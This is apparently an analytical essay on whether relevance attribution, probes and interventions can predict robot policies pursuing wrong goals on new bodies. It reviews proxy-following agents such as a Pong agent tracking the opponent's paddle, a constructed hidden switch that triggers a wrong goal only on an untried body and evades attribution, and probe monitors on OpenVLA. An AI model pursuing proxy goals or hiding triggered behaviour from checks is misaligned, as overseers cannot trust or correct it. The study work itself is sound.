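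When the policy is moved to a new white arm and the cup is on the left, the right score is 4 and the left score is 3, so the arm reaches right, away from the cup. Relevance analysis divides the 4 into −2 for the cup's position and 6 for the arm's colour, which means the cup's position counted against reaching right but the colour outweighed it. In the familiar scene, the two inputs had nearly equal relevance, which gave little indication of what the policy would do when they conflicted.

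The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If contributions of 2 and −1.99 reach a unit with a relevance of 1, their sum is 0.01, and the rule assigns them 200 and −199. A stabilised version, ε-LRP, moves the denominator away from zero by a small number ε:

R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / ( s_j + ε·sign(s_j) ) ] R_j, where s_j = Σ_k z_kj

With ε = 0.25, the two relevances shrink to about 7.7 and −7.7. But they add up to 0.04 instead of 1, so the stabilised rule no longer conserves the total. Other versions of the rule give more weight to positive contributions or ignore negative ones.

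Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are alternatives to LRP. A gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In this example, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same result as the basic rule because the network has no constant terms. Occlusion replaces an input with a neutral value, here 0, and measures how much the score falls. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is an input's average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The cup alone would give a right score of 4, the colour alone 6, and both together 9. The cup therefore adds 4 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5.

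| Method | Cup, familiar scene | Arm colour, familiar scene | Cup, conflict | Arm colour, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, or gradient × input | 4 | 5 | −2 | 6 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 3.5 | 5.5 | −1 | 5 |

All four methods give the arm's colour more relevance than the cup, but how much more varies by method. There is no true value to check them against, because each method defines a "share of responsibility" differently. They also differ in how much computation they require. LRP takes one backward pass through the network, while exact Shapley values require the score for every combination of inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs.

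### From single inputs to limbs and modules

Because LRP divides the output among the inputs, an analyst can add up the relevance of all the pixels that show the arm, all the words of an instruction, or all the readings from one limb. These sums can hide opposing effects. For example, the colour's relevance of 5 in the familiar scene was the sum of 6 through one unit and −1 through the other. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation, but then the shares no longer add up to the output.

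Propagation can also stop partway, which gives the relevance of modules instead of inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped at a transformer's attention heads, the parallel units that exchange information between tokens, to find out which ones mattered. In Devin and colleagues' design, an analyst could stop where the task module's code meets the joint readings. High relevance for the code wouldn't prove that the task determined the movement, because the code may also identify the arm. The analyst would have to continue back to the task module's inputs.

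When limbs exchange messages, the route matters as well as the starting point. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, developed a method for graph networks, in which connected nodes pass information to one another over several layers. Their method, GNN-LRP, assigns relevance to whole walks, such as foot to shin to torso. In its simplest form, it takes the relevance R_LM of the last step, from node L to node M, and asks how much of it depended on the link λ_KL that brought information to L one layer earlier:

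R_KLM = λ_KL · ∂R_LM / ∂λ_KL

Repeating this step extends the walk back to the first layer. GNN-LRP replaces the derivative with an LRP step, which works better on deep networks. The number of walks is a problem because ten limbs that can all exchange information have a million possible walks through five layers. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to find the most relevant walks without computing them all.

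Schnake and colleagues demonstrated GNN-LRP on sentiment analysis, molecular property prediction and image classification. In a limb policy, it might show whether a leg's command depended on a target near another leg or on the length of the creature's longest limb. No one appears to have tried this on a robot.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs extra rules for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas the basic rule assumes fixed weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers skipped whole blocks of the network. A newer version, AttnLRP, has rules for attention and for the layers that rescale numbers, and preserves the total relevance at every layer. The software in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record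 of operations that a machine learning library keeps while running a model. This could suit a policy assembled from different kinds of module, since an analyst wouldn't have to write a new procedure for each combination.

VLAs pose a further difficulty because many produce an action by refining random noise over several steps. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) combines attention weights with gradients across all these steps to score image patches, instruction words and the robot's state. On two simulated benchmarks, masking high-scoring patches disrupted a VLA more than masking random ones. But the method scales the image scores and the word scores separately, so its final maps can show which word mattered most, but not whether the words mattered more than the image.

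### Images, joints and time

The most detailed relevance study of robot arms is Kim and Choi's *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023). They trained policies for three simulated tasks (reaching a target, inserting a peg and opening a door) and for a reaching task on a real Baxter robot. Each policy received a camera image, the arm's joint positions and velocities, and sometimes the position and velocity of the hand. Each policy was tested on the same arm it was trained on.

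Standard rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assume positive inputs and outputs, but joint angles and motor torques can be negative. Kim and Choi changed the signs while preserving the size of each contribution. They also weighted each joint's torque by how far it moved the hand. These weights depend on the arm's geometry, so anyone comparing relevance between two bodies would have to recalculate them.

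The image accounted for about 20% of the relevance in simulated reaching, 60% in peg insertion, 30% in door opening and 35% on the Baxter robot. Positions accounted for most of the rest, and velocities accounted for the least. Three attribution methods gave broadly similar results.

Relevance also shifted during each movement, which the averages don't show. The image had high relevance at the start, and then joint position took over. Kim and Choi attribute this to training the policies on a few conditions, such as four target positions. The arm's joints are in similar positions early in every movement, so only the image distinguishes one condition from another. Later, the joint positions alone are enough to identify which practised movement the arm is making. When they moved the target in mid-reach, the relevance of joint position dropped suddenly and that of the image rose, but joint position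 recovered after several steps.

A policy that recognizes a practised movement by its joint positions could have trouble on an arm with different proportions, because that arm would pass through different positions on the way to the same target. This is only an inference from familiar arms, but it suggests a new body might disturb the late part of a reach more than the early choice of direction.

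The heatmaps were harder to interpret. In the door task, the most relevant image points seemed unrelated to the door, yet the arm opened it. These points could be a shortcut that would fail in another room, or harmless landmarks that help the policy locate objects. Success in the training conditions isn't enough to tell which.

In larger policies, an input's influence also changes over time. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, divided successful LIBERO trials into phases and intervened on one type of input at a time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the most influential type changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. An average over a whole trial can therefore understate the influence of an input that matters only briefly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, instruction words contributed less to the actions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 than the images or the robot's state did, although a simple classifier could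 still identify the requested target from the policies' internal representations. The instruction's small average share is more worrying here because these policies mostly picked up the original object when asked for another. It would be unremarkable if the instruction only had to settle the target at the start.

### Following relevance through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured relevance repeatedly during training. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of inputs, added up the relevance on each object, and averaged the results. Because the inputs stayed the same, any change in relevance came from changes in the agent's weights.

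Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks by the end of training, and agents trained with A2C and PPO had about 20%. The game score did not reveal this difference, since the QR-DQN agents scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents. But when the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at some stages of training, while the others performed nearly as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little relevance, did not measurably affect any of the agents.

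Beylier and colleagues came closer to testing agents' goals with a two-ball version of Pong. The second ball earned the agent nothing in one variant and a reward for each return in another. They gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the most relevance, even after the balls swapped colours. In agents from the first variant, the worthless ball still had some relevance, and they sometimes played it.

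The study also included a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints, which had to press one of four buttons according to the colour of a screen. The buttons never moved, and the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. When they trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, the buttons had significantly more relevance for those agents (p = 0.009).

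That fits the suspicion, but the agents with moving buttons also performed far worse, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. Some of the difference in relevance could therefore come from the difference in skill. A more direct test would train an agent with fixed buttons, then move them and record whether it pressed the old places.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

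In ordinary Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents could play the game well while largely ignoring the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent that lines up its paddle with the opponent's will therefore usually hit the ball.

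Delfosse and colleagues discovered this with a concept bottleneck, a design that makes a policy base its decisions on quantities people can understand. Their agents receive a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a small network uses these to choose an action. After training, the researchers converted the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

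To check whether the agents were relying on the opponent's position instead of the ball's, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The concept-based agents dropped to the level of random play, and so did ordinary agents that learned from images. Heatmaps for the ordinary agents had looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, but they couldn't show that the agents were using the opponent's position as a substitute for the ball's. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, the new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

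Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment. But with the opponent hidden, the agents couldn't even catch the ball, which looks like a capability failure caused by a missing cue. The researchers also built a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This version better distinguishes goal misalignment from capability failure because the cue stays visible but points to the wrong place. An agent that skilfully lined up with the motionless paddle would be pursuing a proxy.

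### Policies that people can read

An engineer may not need a separate relevance method if the policy itself is readable. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly as the policy. Converting a trained network into a tree can change its behaviour considerably, and the tree then no longer explains the original policy. SYMPOL avoids this problem because the tree it trains is the policy that runs.

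They tested it in DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree contained no rule for finding the goal. The agent followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and it avoided stepping into lava. As expected from the tree, the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. When they retrained it with both in random places, the new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

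The researchers present this as a case of goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, an agent that gets stuck has not clearly pursued another goal, though it did follow an unintended rule. The tree reveals the rule, but someone still has to decide whether following it counts as having a goal. Marton (2026) acknowledges in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that trees also have trouble with complex inputs such as images, so this approach can't yet replace a camera-based robot policy.

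In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025) compared neural networks with policies that add up many small decision trees. In their MiniGrid task, the agent had to pick up the one of three balls that matched a named colour. A red box was next to the correct ball, next to a wrong one, or absent. Averaged over five training runs per policy type, the tree policies did better in all three situations.

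Fuhrer and colleagues then calculated Shapley values for the last action of a successful trial, when the box was next to the right ball. For the trees, the target ball had the highest value, followed by the instruction. For the neural network, the instruction had a negative value, and the squares around the target strongly influenced the choice of action. The researchers conclude that the network relied on misleading cues and lacked a goal-oriented strategy.

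The scores in the three situations are better evidence for this than the Shapley values, which describe one action in one successful trial. A negative value for the instruction means that it lowered the score for picking up the ball, relative to the calculation's baseline, not that the network ignored it. In the two-arm example, the cup also had a negative value in the conflict, even though the policy was certainly using it.

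### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Fuhrer and colleagues knew about the red box because they had put it there. Checking whether a policy uses a particular cue is much easier than discovering a cue no one has thought of.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods could confirm known shortcuts and detect unknown ones in image classifiers. They trained some classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the analyst knew what to look for, heatmaps could confirm reliance on the tag or the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur. When the analyst didn't know and examined only images without the cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished these classifiers from normal ones. In a study with 200 participants, those given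 no hint about possible shortcuts couldn't detect them with any of the explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some methods' ability to find unknown shortcuts.

Comparing many heatmaps may help an analyst find different strategies. Delzer and Bender describe SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by similarity for this purpose. They tried it on a handwritten-digit classifier, with half of the zeros coloured red. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. In harder tests, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with cues that had very few counterexamples. Robot data may well have both problems, since a black arm might fetch a cup in only a handful of recordings.

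The Pong fault is the clearest case of an unsuspected shortcut in a policy, and researchers found it through a readable tree. However, the list of objects already included the opponent's paddle, and the list of relations included distance. Beylier and colleagues' method has a similar limit because someone has to label the objects in advance.

When a policy is moved to a new robot body, the arm is the most obvious proxy to check. It is easy to label because it is usually in view and software can work out which pixels it covers, as *Cloak* does for the gripper. An analyst could add up the relevance of those pixels at the moment when the policy chooses between the cup and the bowl. A policy also needs to see its arm to control it, so a high total would have to be followed by a test with a different arm. Analysts would probably not think to check less obvious proxies, such as the green channel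 in the maze experiments.

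## Can relevance analysis predict a wrong goal on a body not yet tried?

No published study appears to have tested this. Relevance studies mostly explain behaviour that researchers have already seen, whereas a prediction has to be made before anyone runs the policy on the new body. To test such a prediction, researchers would need to run the policy on several bodies not used to design the score and record the executed goal in each trial.

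The relevance score also has to predict errors better than simpler methods do. Engineers can count the tasks that several robots share in the training data without looking inside the network. If policies trained with little overlap fetch the wrong object more often, that count already predicts some of the errors, and a relevance score that only rises and falls with it adds no information. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* predicts agents' choices from their training history, so the score has to improve on that method too.

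### A switch that no training body reveals

A complete relevance analysis of a policy on its training bodies can miss a wrong goal on a new body. Suppose a policy has three inputs, t, c and b. The red cup's position, t, is +1 at the right end of the bench and −1 at the left. The position of a blue tray, c, is coded the same way, and the tray usually stood beside the cup in training. The body indicator, b, is 0 for an arm with a two-finger gripper and 1 for an arm with a five-fingered hand. Every training arm had a gripper.

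The network first computes a switch s from the body indicator, and then a score for reaching right:

s = max(0, 2b − 1)

right = max(0, t − 2s) + max(0, c + 2s − 2)

The score for reaching left has the same form with the signs of t and c reversed, and the arm goes to the end with the higher score. With a gripper, s is 0. The second term is then always 0, because c − 2 is never positive, so the arm goes to the cup. With the hand, s is 1. The first term is then always 0, so the arm goes to the tray.

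The table gives the relevance of each object for the winning score, according to the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Body and scene | Where the arm reaches | Relevance of cup | Relevance of tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, tray beside cup | Cup and tray | 1 | 0 |
| Gripper, tray at other end | Cup | 1 | 0 |
| Hand, tray beside cup | Cup and tray | 0 | 1 |
| Hand, tray at other end | Tray | 0 | 1 |

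On the training bodies, relevance analysis, gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give exactly zero for both the tray and the body indicator in every scene. Moving the tray away from the cup doesn't reveal the wrong goal, because an arm with a gripper still finds the cup. An analyst could spot the switch by reading the weights of a network this small, but could hardly do so in a network with billions of weights.

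Suppose an engineer sets b to 1 and feeds the policy the same scenes, without moving any robot. The tray's relevance rises to 1 and the cup's falls to 0, even when the tray is beside the cup. In that case, the engineer couldn't detect the error from the policy's output, because the arm would reach to the correct end. When the tray is at the other end, the engineer can see the error from the output alone.

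For a real policy, the engineer would supply rendered images of the new arm, plausible joint readings and a description of the body. These inputs must include whatever triggers the switch. If the trigger is the way light reflects off the real hand, a plain rendering may leave the switch off. The description must also follow the conventions used in training, or it could cause the kind of collapse that Malladi and colleagues found with rewritten robot files. A wrong goal might also emerge only halfway through a movement, in a pose missing from the supplied inputs.

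### What familiar data can reveal

The switch is invented, but real networks can also contain parts that matter only in new situations. The parentheses classifiers that judged new strings by their first symbol are an example. Li and colleagues trained 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, and 18 of them behaved this way. None of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay did. That fits the idea of a leftover rule, because nothing in ordinary training would change a part that has no effect on the training examples, while weight decay would shrink it.

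*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting generalization failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability research. Li and colleagues had some success, though, in predicting which rule each network would apply to new strings by examining only how it processed familiar ones. They looked for attention heads that tracked where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. However, about a third of the networks that followed this rule had no such head.

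They then compared this signal with two other predictors. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor | New networks, settings already seen | New networks, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
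| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings alone gave the best predictions until the researchers tested on a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor hadn't seen. Similarly, the share of common tasks might predict wrong goals well among robot policies trained on similar data, but fail for a new mixture of robots. A fair comparison therefore has to hold out training mixtures as well as bodies.

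The tracking heads were useful for predicting behaviour even when they didn't produce it. When Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one common type of tracking head followed the nesting rule more closely. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (ρ = 0.24). An intervention that has little effect on a training arm may therefore have a large effect on a new one.

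The researchers studied hundreds of networks with known outcomes, all of which read strings of parentheses. A robotics laboratory usually has a few policies and has observed each on a few bodies.

### Running the policy in altered situations

Another way to expose a hidden dependence is to change the situation and run the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic (*ReCCoVER*, 2022) did this in two small simulated worlds. In one, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drop them at their destination. The policy also received a description of the passenger, which normally correlated with the destination. The researchers deliberately trained a faulty policy by scrambling the destination input, so that it learned to rely on the description.

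Their procedure finds moments when the policy's estimate of future reward peaks, such as just before a drop-off. It then forces one input to an unusual value and runs the policy for a few steps. The policy might fail only because the altered task is impossible, so the procedure also runs policies trained without some of the inputs. It reports a fault if one of these does much better than the original policy.

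The procedure examined 16 such moments in the taxi world, with about nine alterations each. It reported faults in four, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. In the other world, it detected a policy that followed the car in front through a red light. It reported no faults after Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both policies to use the right inputs.

The researchers had planted these faults themselves, and they chose by hand the few sets of inputs to compare. They did not change the agent's body. But a body description is another input, so the same procedure could set b to 1 in the invented example and watch the arm go to the tray. With a real policy, the simulated robot would also have to move like the described one, or a failure could come from the mismatch between them.

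### Scoring shortcuts without running the robot

Two scores from October 2026 need no robot trials, although their designers used trials to validate them. The first, action margin, comes from *When Listening Becomes Easier*, which repeated Xing and colleagues' swapped-viewpoint test on two LIBERO tasks.

Let h be the average of the network's final-layer activations for the action it is about to produce. For a swapped scene, c_task is the average of h over training scenes with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average over training scenes with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

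m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin is −1 if the activations match those for the instructed task and +1 if they match those for the task that went with the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, *When Listening Becomes Easier* found that policies with higher margins also attempted the wrong task more often. The rankings by margin and by frequency of wrong-task attempts agreed closely (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

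An arm's colour could replace the viewpoint. Then c_task would come from the white arm fetching the cup, c_cue from the black arm fetching the bowl, and h from a rendered image of a new black arm with the instruction to fetch the cup. No one appears to have tried this. However, an unfamiliar body could push h far from both averages in an unrelated direction. The margin would then be close to zero, which an engineer might mistake for an even balance between the instruction and the cue.

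The same paper also shows that a model can score high on a plausible measure and still attempt the wrong task. The measure, "language share", compares how far the activations move when the instruction changes with how far they move when the view changes. The researchers trained some models to pay less attention to images, which raised this share above 90% in every model tested. Yet π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials, and π0.5 in 79%.

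Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, use pairs of edited inputs for their score, GroundFscore. A null edit should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object away from the gripper's path. A causal edit should change it by a known amount, such as naming a different object. R is the average unwanted response to null edits, relative to the size of the correct action. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes after causal edits. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

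GF = 2S(1 − R) / ( S + (1 − R) )

A policy that does not use its camera input has a perfect R of 0 for visual edits, but its S is also 0, so it scores 0. A policy with an R of 0.2 and an S of 0.5 scores about 0.62.

Liu and colleagues compared GroundFscore with failures on a real robot, such as reaching for a distracting object near the wrist camera or lifting the gripper after it had closed on nothing. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding these failures, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. The 95% interval for the difference was wide (0.12 to 0.68) but excluded zero. Either R or S alone was a much weaker predictor.

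The study did not change the robot's body. To apply the score to a new arm, researchers would need to know how the correct action changes on that arm. Liu and colleagues got this from pairs of expert recordings. No such recordings exist for a zero-shot body, though a motion planner might supply a substitute. Both scores also rank policies, but an engineer with one policy and five candidate arms needs to know on which arms the policy will pursue the wrong goal. Neither study tested whether the scores can predict that.

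### Reading a goal and changing it

A relevance method in the strict sense divides an output among its inputs, which neither action margin nor GroundFscore does. A probe is a separate classifier trained to read information from a policy's internal activations, whether or not the policy uses that information. A causal intervention changes an input or an activation and measures what happens to the action.

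In the body-switch example, a probe could read the tray's position with any arm, because the position is always among the inputs. The probe would not show that the position matters only with the hand. Moving the tray would show this, because it would redirect an arm with the hand but have no effect on one with a gripper.

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) used both probes and interventions on OpenVLA in the shared scene of LIBERO-Goal and recorded which goal it executed in each trial. When they gave instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials (79%) and stalled in the other 25. It succeeded in 78% of trials with plain instructions, so the prohibition made no detectable difference.

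The researchers trained a probe to predict which task OpenVLA would carry out. It raised an alarm in all 95 trials with a forbidden task, but also in all 25 stalls, when the robot had obeyed the prohibition by doing nothing. The probe was detecting the task named in the instruction, and checking the instruction for the word "not" would have worked equally well. A different classifier detected "not" perfectly from activations in an early layer, although the word had almost no influence on what the robot did.

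The probe was more useful when the instruction changed partway through a trial. In 285 such trials, OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35%, stalled in 57% and completed a wrong task in 8%. Srivastava and Aqlan scored monitors on how well they distinguished trials in which the robot followed the change from those in which it didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Monitor | All task pairs together | Within a task pair |
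|---|---|---|
| Probe inside OpenVLA | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Separate classifier using the image and instruction | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Past failure rate for the task pair and time of change | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The separate classifier did about as well without access to OpenVLA's activations. The simple failure rate did best overall, but the researchers calculated it from the same trials they scored, which gave it an unfair advantage. Within a task pair, the probe did better than this baseline, but the difference could have been due to chance. The monitors also made their judgements 60 steps after the instruction changed, while the robot was already moving. They could help engineers stop a robot in time, but they did not predict its goal before the trial.

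A probe can also find a goal at layers where editing the activations has little effect. A fixed adjustment to the activations for the instruction's words at layer 8 redirected the robot in 12 of 18 trials. Fixed adjustments and one-time replacements at layers 12 to 20 redirected it in none of 158 trials, even though the goal was still readable there. At layer 24, redirecting the robot required replacing the activations for every part of the action, which worked in 15 of 18 trials.

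### Convincing pictures from random networks

Relevance methods can themselves be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, did not. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both this check and a second one, which used networks trained on random labels.

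Layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly in a similar test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. This is probably because the method multiplies weights by activations, so shapes in the image can survive even when the weights are random. A heatmap that outlines the arm and the cup may therefore reflect the camera image more than the policy.

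*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to probes and causal methods, which can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and comparing the results.

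*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) notes a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the randomization check's results depend on the data, so the check should not be the only basis for comparing methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass the check and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

Relevance can also stay the same while behaviour changes, which is a more direct worry for predicting behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an agent that played Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as relevant as the agent's own character. When the researchers altered the displayed score, the agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the score's relevance hardly changed. Across the alterations, changes in relevance correlated only weakly with changes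 in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

The opposite error also occurs. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods can indicate that a classifier relies on a misleading cue when it doesn't. An engineer who trusted such a result might reject a policy that would have fetched the cup correctly.

Relevance analysis can still suggest hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps this way and testing those hypotheses by changing the game itself. They surveyed 46 claims about agents based on heatmaps and found further experimental support for only three. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses.

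A hypothesis of this kind has to specify the relevant input, what the policy has learned from it and how the policy should behave as a result. For example, if the arm's pixels are highly relevant when the policy chooses an object, the policy may have learned to infer the object from the arm's colour. Recolouring the arm should then make it go to the other object. If the arm still goes to the cup, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the heatmap looks convincing.

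### A test that relevance could fail

Researchers could test this with ten simulated arms that can all reach and grasp the same objects. For each arm, they would train 20 policies on the other nine, using training mixtures that differ in how closely body and task are linked, with several seeds per mixture. That makes 200 policies, which is probably too many for large VLAs but manageable for small networks. Some policies should learn from data with no link between body and task, to show what relevance looks like without that shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* makes a similar comparison between models with and without misleading cues.

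Before running a policy on the untried arm, the researchers would give it rendered images and a description of that arm. They would calculate the relevance of the arm's pixels, the body description, the instruction and each object when the policy chooses a target. In a compositional policy, they would also do this for each module. They would then repeat the analysis on a randomized copy of the policy and discard any measure that looks the same in both.

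They would then intervene on the most relevant cue. If it is the arm's colour, they would recolour the arm in the images, keep everything else the same, and check whether the first predicted movement turns towards the other object. They would also test a few cues with low relevance scores, to find any that affect the movement despite those scores. From these results, they would write down the probability that each policy will pursue the wrong object on the missing arm.

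They would run the two-by-two test of old and new arms only after that, recording which object the arm delivers. They would report separately any policies that can't control the missing arm. They would fit the score on some arms and training mixtures and test it on others, to avoid tuning it to the answers.

The comparison should include the share of common tasks, the policy's training history and its rate of wrong choices on familiar arms. It should also include a much simpler use of the rendered images, checking which object the first predicted movement aims at. This check could be hard to outperform. If the simulator is accurate enough for complete trials, engineers can run those instead. Relevance analysis would be most valuable where no such simulator exists, or where it draws attention to a cue that nobody had thought to change.

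Even a fairly accurate score could produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10% of combinations of policy and arm lead to a wrong goal, and that the score flags 80% of them but also 13% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 combinations, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 117, so about three in five alarms would be false. That rate might be acceptable if engineers respond to an alarm only by running another test, but not if they respond by discarding the policy.

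The case for relevance would fail if adding it to the simpler predictors did not improve predictions on the missing arms. If the interventions worked equally well on randomly chosen cues, relevance would not even help researchers choose what to test. The most damaging result would be a group of policies that showed low relevance for the body and did not respond to the interventions, even with the new arm's images and description, but then skilfully delivered the bowl when run on that arm.
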